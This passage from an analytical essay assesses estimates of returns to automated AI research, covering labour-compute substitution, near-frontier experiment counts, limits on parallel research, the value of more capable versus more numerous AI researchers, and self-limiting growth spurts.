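| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
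| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The last row addresses a possible confusion of cause and effect. If researchers become more productive, a lab may pay them more and also give them more compute, without substituting one for the other. Whitfill and Wu therefore used only the part of the price changes that they could predict from local wages for skilled workers, which a single lab hardly influences.

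Their description of the results as qualitatively similar throughout is true of the second column but too generous for the first. There, calculating compute prices differently lowers the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make labour and compute weak complements. With data from 2020 onwards, the estimate is less than one standard error above 1.

### Objections to the estimates

When Whitfill and Wu posted their results online, a reader pointed out that their source for training compute lists only notable models and misses most of what labs spend. Their method implies that OpenAI's research compute in 2023 and 2024 cost about $30 million, but the company spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024 alone. One of the authors replied that an undercount does not bias σ if its size is unrelated to relative prices. This is correct, but the undercount may well have grown over the decade as labs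 ran more experiments per released model. Relative prices also changed steadily over that period, so the two would then be related. The author conceded that the discrepancy should make people less confident in the estimates.

Another reader doubted that labs choose the cheapest mix of researchers and chips. He guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its output 1.5-fold, while doubling its chips would raise it only 1.18-fold. The cheapest mix would then require spending about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on chips. He believed that Anthropic spent only 0.28 times as much, which is too low by a factor of nine. The author replied that the ratio in OpenAI's reported spending is 0.7, but this is still too low by a factor of 3.5. Besides the limits on hiring, possible reasons for the gap include chips that come as part of an investment deal and compute that a lab stockpiles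 for later. The author agreed that such costs would bias σ if they changed over time, and suggested including the previous year's headcount in the regression.

In that discussion, Whitfill and Wu leaned towards the version with near-frontier experiments. They reasoned that if raw compute were the right measure, adding training compute to the regression should not change the slope, but it changes the slope completely. They also admitted that this logic is far from airtight, because an extra variable can make a wrong equation worse. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. That seems right, because the two estimates contradict each other and share the same weak data.

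### Counting experiments instead of chips

A separate argument for the second version does not rely on the regression. The compute available for AI experiments has varied by around eight orders of magnitude, far more than the number of researchers. If labour and raw compute were strong complements, labour would by now be so scarce relative to compute that more chips would be almost worthless. Yet labs keep buying chips, and researchers keep asking for more.

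Near-frontier experiments avoid this problem because their number has barely changed. Suppose a useful experiment takes 1% of the compute used in the largest training run. A lab with 1,000 units of compute whose largest run takes 100 can run 1,000 such experiments. If both figures grow a thousandfold, it can still run 1,000. Davidson, who worked on Forethought's estimates, used this argument to justify the modest reduction in those estimates to account for fixed experiment compute.

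If the number of useful experiments stayed constant while efficiency tripled every year, past progress already happened under the condition that automation would impose. The growth in research effort then came from labour alone, and the return to cognitive labour is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of staff. For OpenAI, that is 1.10 / 0.85, or 1.29, whatever the weight of compute, compared with 0.32 from the same data when chips were the input.

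Even the figure of 1.29 holds only if the number of experiments stayed exactly constant. If OpenAI's largest training runs grew 4.5-fold a year, in line with the trend for notable models, while its total compute grew 3.7-fold, the number of experiments it could run fell by 18% a year. Cognitive labour would have had to make up for that loss, and with a compute weight of 0.67, its return would be about 2.5.

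These calculations assume a Cobb-Douglas production function and would fail if the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments were near 0. Extra researchers would then be useless without extra experiments, so labs would have gained nothing from tripling their staff while the number of experiments stayed constant. Moderate complementarity fits the record better. But one critic of this view asked what would happen at a lab whose researchers thought ten times more slowly. A strong version of the theory implies that more chips would be worthless to them because they could not keep up with the experiments they already had. Even a defender of the near-frontier version agreed that this is implausible, since the slow researchers could still run all their experiments at a large scale or let a program search through many designs.

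Better software could also relieve the shortage of experiments. Eth and Davidson note that algorithmic improvements have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, as well as the running of finished models. If software efficiency doubles, a lab with fixed chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a given kind. Both inputs double, so the full r applies even if they are complements. Whitfill accepted this point in the online discussion and said it had changed his view.

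The argument depends on training and inference efficiency improving together, which is uncertain. Experiments consist mostly of training, whereas automated researchers need efficient inference (running trained models). If labour and experiments are complements, the slower of the two improvements limits overall research progress.

Counting near-frontier experiments weakens the argument further, because software gains reduce the compute an experiment needs only if the target capability stays the same. If a lab always uses its full training budget to build the best model it can, an experiment at 1% of that budget takes as much compute as before. To run more experiments, the lab would have to stop trying to build more capable models for a while and learn to train a model of fixed capability with less and less compute. Such gains might be smaller on fixed hardware, because much past progress came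 from methods that help mainly in large training runs.

For a lab that automates its research, an r of 0.96 is therefore three times too high if raw compute is the scarce input and better software does not reduce the compute that experiments need. It is about right if software improves labour and experiments equally, and too low if past researchers were already limited to a constant number of useful experiments.

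### Limits on parallel research

Jones's equation sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at the same time. With λ = 0.6, a millionfold increase in research effort makes progress about 4,000 times as fast. A lab whose efficiency had been tripling every year would then triple it every 2.2 hours. Many experiments take longer than that to run, and some ideas only occur to people after they see the result of the previous experiment. If a project needs ten week-long experiments in a row, no number of researchers can finish it in less than ten weeks unless they shorten the experiments.

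The past gives little information about such jumps. Research effort at the labs has roughly tripled each year, so estimates of λ describe what happens when effort changes by a small factor. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed an alternative in which the current quality of software limits how much extra effort can achieve. Effort and software quality become complements. A simple function of this kind is:

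dA/dt = θ · [½ · A^ρ + ½ · R^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ below 0

If effort R becomes very large, its term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, and the absolute rate of progress depends only on A. The lab then cannot make faster progress until its software improves.

The table shows how many times as fast progress becomes when effort suddenly rises, under this function with ρ = −0.5 and under Jones's equation with λ = β = 0.5. In both cases, A and R start at 1.

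| Increase in effort | 2× | 10× | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones's equation | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 |
| With complements | 1.37 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

The two give almost the same result for a doubling. They also give identical results for a period in which effort and efficiency both triple every year, because each then implies steady growth and a return of 1. Data from such a period therefore cannot distinguish them, even though their forecasts for a millionfold increase differ by a factor of 250.

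With a limit of this kind, an r above 1 does not imply an explosion, even if the past estimate of r is correct. Replacing R with R^1.2 gives the alternative function a return of 1.2. Under full automation on fixed chips, effort rises with efficiency, and progress speeds up at first, as Jones's equation predicts. But the growth rate never exceeds four times its starting value, so efficiency ends up growing exponentially at a high rate and does not reach infinity.

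No one yet knows how tight the limit is, and Trammell's function is harder to estimate than Jones's. Faster experiments and AI researchers that think faster than people would both loosen the limit. No field of science has yet reached a point where more research was useless, but none has increased its effort a thousandfold in a year. Forecasts that apply a historical λ to a sudden jump are probably too high, at least for the first months after automation.

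### Better researchers or more of them

A lab could use an efficiency gain to train a better model instead of running more copies of the old one. Whether this raises or lowers the return depends on how much the gain improves the model's ability and how much that improvement is worth.

Suppose a lab's software becomes 16 times as efficient, which is four doublings. The lab could then run 16 times as many copies of its model, or train a model that scores twice as high on some measure of ability. Since four doublings of efficiency produce only one doubling of ability, an r of 1.2 measured in efficiency is only 0.3 measured in ability. The argument that past estimates of r are too high relies on this conversion, because efficiency has grown much faster than intelligence on most scales.

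But one doubling of ability may be worth several doublings in numbers. If one researcher with twice the ability is worth 32 ordinary ones, the better model adds as much to research as five doublings in numbers, and the effective return is 1.2 × 5/4, or 1.5. If the better researcher is worth only eight ordinary ones, the effective return is 1.2 × 3/4, or 0.9. In that case the lab would do better to run more copies, if the efficiency gain applies to running models as well as training them.

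Little evidence supports Forethought's exchange rate, which favours ability by a factor of two. Cunningham and colleagues think too little is known about the returns to intelligence, and about how AI researchers differ from human ones, to write down this part of the model.

There may also be no fixed exchange rate. In Tadepalli's model, AI can do some research tasks and not others, and copies help only with the tasks it can do. If people still have to do a share h of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour can raise research output to at most h^(−1/(1−σ)) times what people would achieve alone, where σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With his value of 0.61 for σ, the limit is about sixfold if AI can do half the tasks and about 370-fold if it can do 90% of them. More copies of a model that can do half the tasks cannot raise output beyond the sixfold limit, but a more capable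 model may.

More capable AI is also not enough without enough chips to run it. If the available chips can supply only as much AI labour as the human researchers provide, total research effort can at most double, however many tasks AI learns to do, because the same chips would be spread over more tasks. This is why Tadepalli requires both of his returns to exceed 1.

He leaves out AI that exceeds the best people. If an AI system became better than any human at choosing research directions, his model would count this only as a gain in efficiency on that task. Such a system might reduce the need for compute by picking better experiments or drawing more reliable conclusions from small ones. This would raise x in Whitfill and Wu's notation. A lab that could learn from runs a ten-thousandth of full size instead of a thousandth could run ten times as many useful experiments on the same chips. Their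 analysis assumes AI is no better at this than people. What Josephson reports in *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities?* about the cost of validating improvements at scale gives some reason for caution.

Past returns to research provide almost no evidence about the value of superhuman ability. A lab can hire more people, and to some extent better people, but it has never been able to hire a researcher ten times as good as its best one. An estimate based only on the number of researchers could therefore be too high or too low.

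### Temporary growth spurts

The remaining problem is that AI may be much better at improving some parts of the software than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where results are cheap to check, such as in making models run faster. They expect smaller gains in designing new architectures, where a proper test may require an expensive training run. They use a model of two algorithms to show how this unevenness can produce an acceleration that ends by itself.

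Training a model in their example requires two processes, and the costs of the two add up. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the processes, overall efficiency A follows from:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

AI improves only the second process. If this process initially accounts for 99% of the costs, making it twice as efficient nearly halves the total. But each improvement reduces its share of the costs, so the next one matters less. Even if the second process became free, the first would still cost 1% of the original total, so overall efficiency could rise at most a hundredfold.

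The table gives a numerical example of this model. AI does all the research on the second process using a fixed stock of chips, so research effort rises in proportion to A. The exponents are λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, which give a return of 1.5 for that process.

| Efficiency of the second process | 1× | 4× | 16× | 64× | 256× | 1,024× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its share of total costs | 99% | 96% | 86% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
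| Overall efficiency | 1× | 3.9× | 14× | 39× | 72× | 91× |
| Growth rate of overall efficiency, relative to the start | 1.00 | 1.26 | 1.39 | 1.05 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

At first, progress accelerates much as the return of 1.5 would suggest. By the time overall efficiency has risen 14-fold, it is growing 39% faster than at the start. After that, the first process accounts for more and more of the costs, and growth falls sharply even though λ and β have not changed. This also weakens the feedback loop, because AI labour grows more slowly when overall efficiency does.

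This resembles the apple-picking model, in which AI runs out of improvements within its reach, except that here AI could keep improving the second process forever, but those improvements would stop mattering. A new model that could also work on the first process would start another spurt.

Past estimates of the returns to research are too high for a lab where AI can work on only some of the processes. Human researchers could always work on whichever process had become the most expensive, so the historical return reflects progress on all of them. In such a lab, the same return holds only until the remaining processes make up most of the cost.

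Cunningham and colleagues also describe how improvements in training and inference software could reinforce each other. More efficient training produces more capable models, which can find ways to make inference cheaper, and cheaper inference provides more AI labour for research on training. This extra loop could make acceleration self-sustaining even if the loop through training efficiency were too weak to do so alone. An estimate of r based only on training efficiency would then be too low. They think the extra loop is weak at present, because AI systems in METR's tests with the NanoGPT speedrun gained little from spending more than a few thousand dollars.

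An acceleration could also remain narrow. The feedback loop only requires AI to get better at improving algorithms, and Cunningham and colleagues think this could plausibly happen before AI gets much better at work that is harder to check. Software efficiency might then improve faster and faster while the abilities that matter to most of the economy improve at the same pace as before.

In the two-process example, a lab that tracked only its overall progress would see nothing wrong until after the peak. The second process's cost share would give an earlier warning, since it falls from 99% to 86% while growth is still speeding up. Labs could record the cost share of each main part of their own training, and how much AI has contributed to improving that part.
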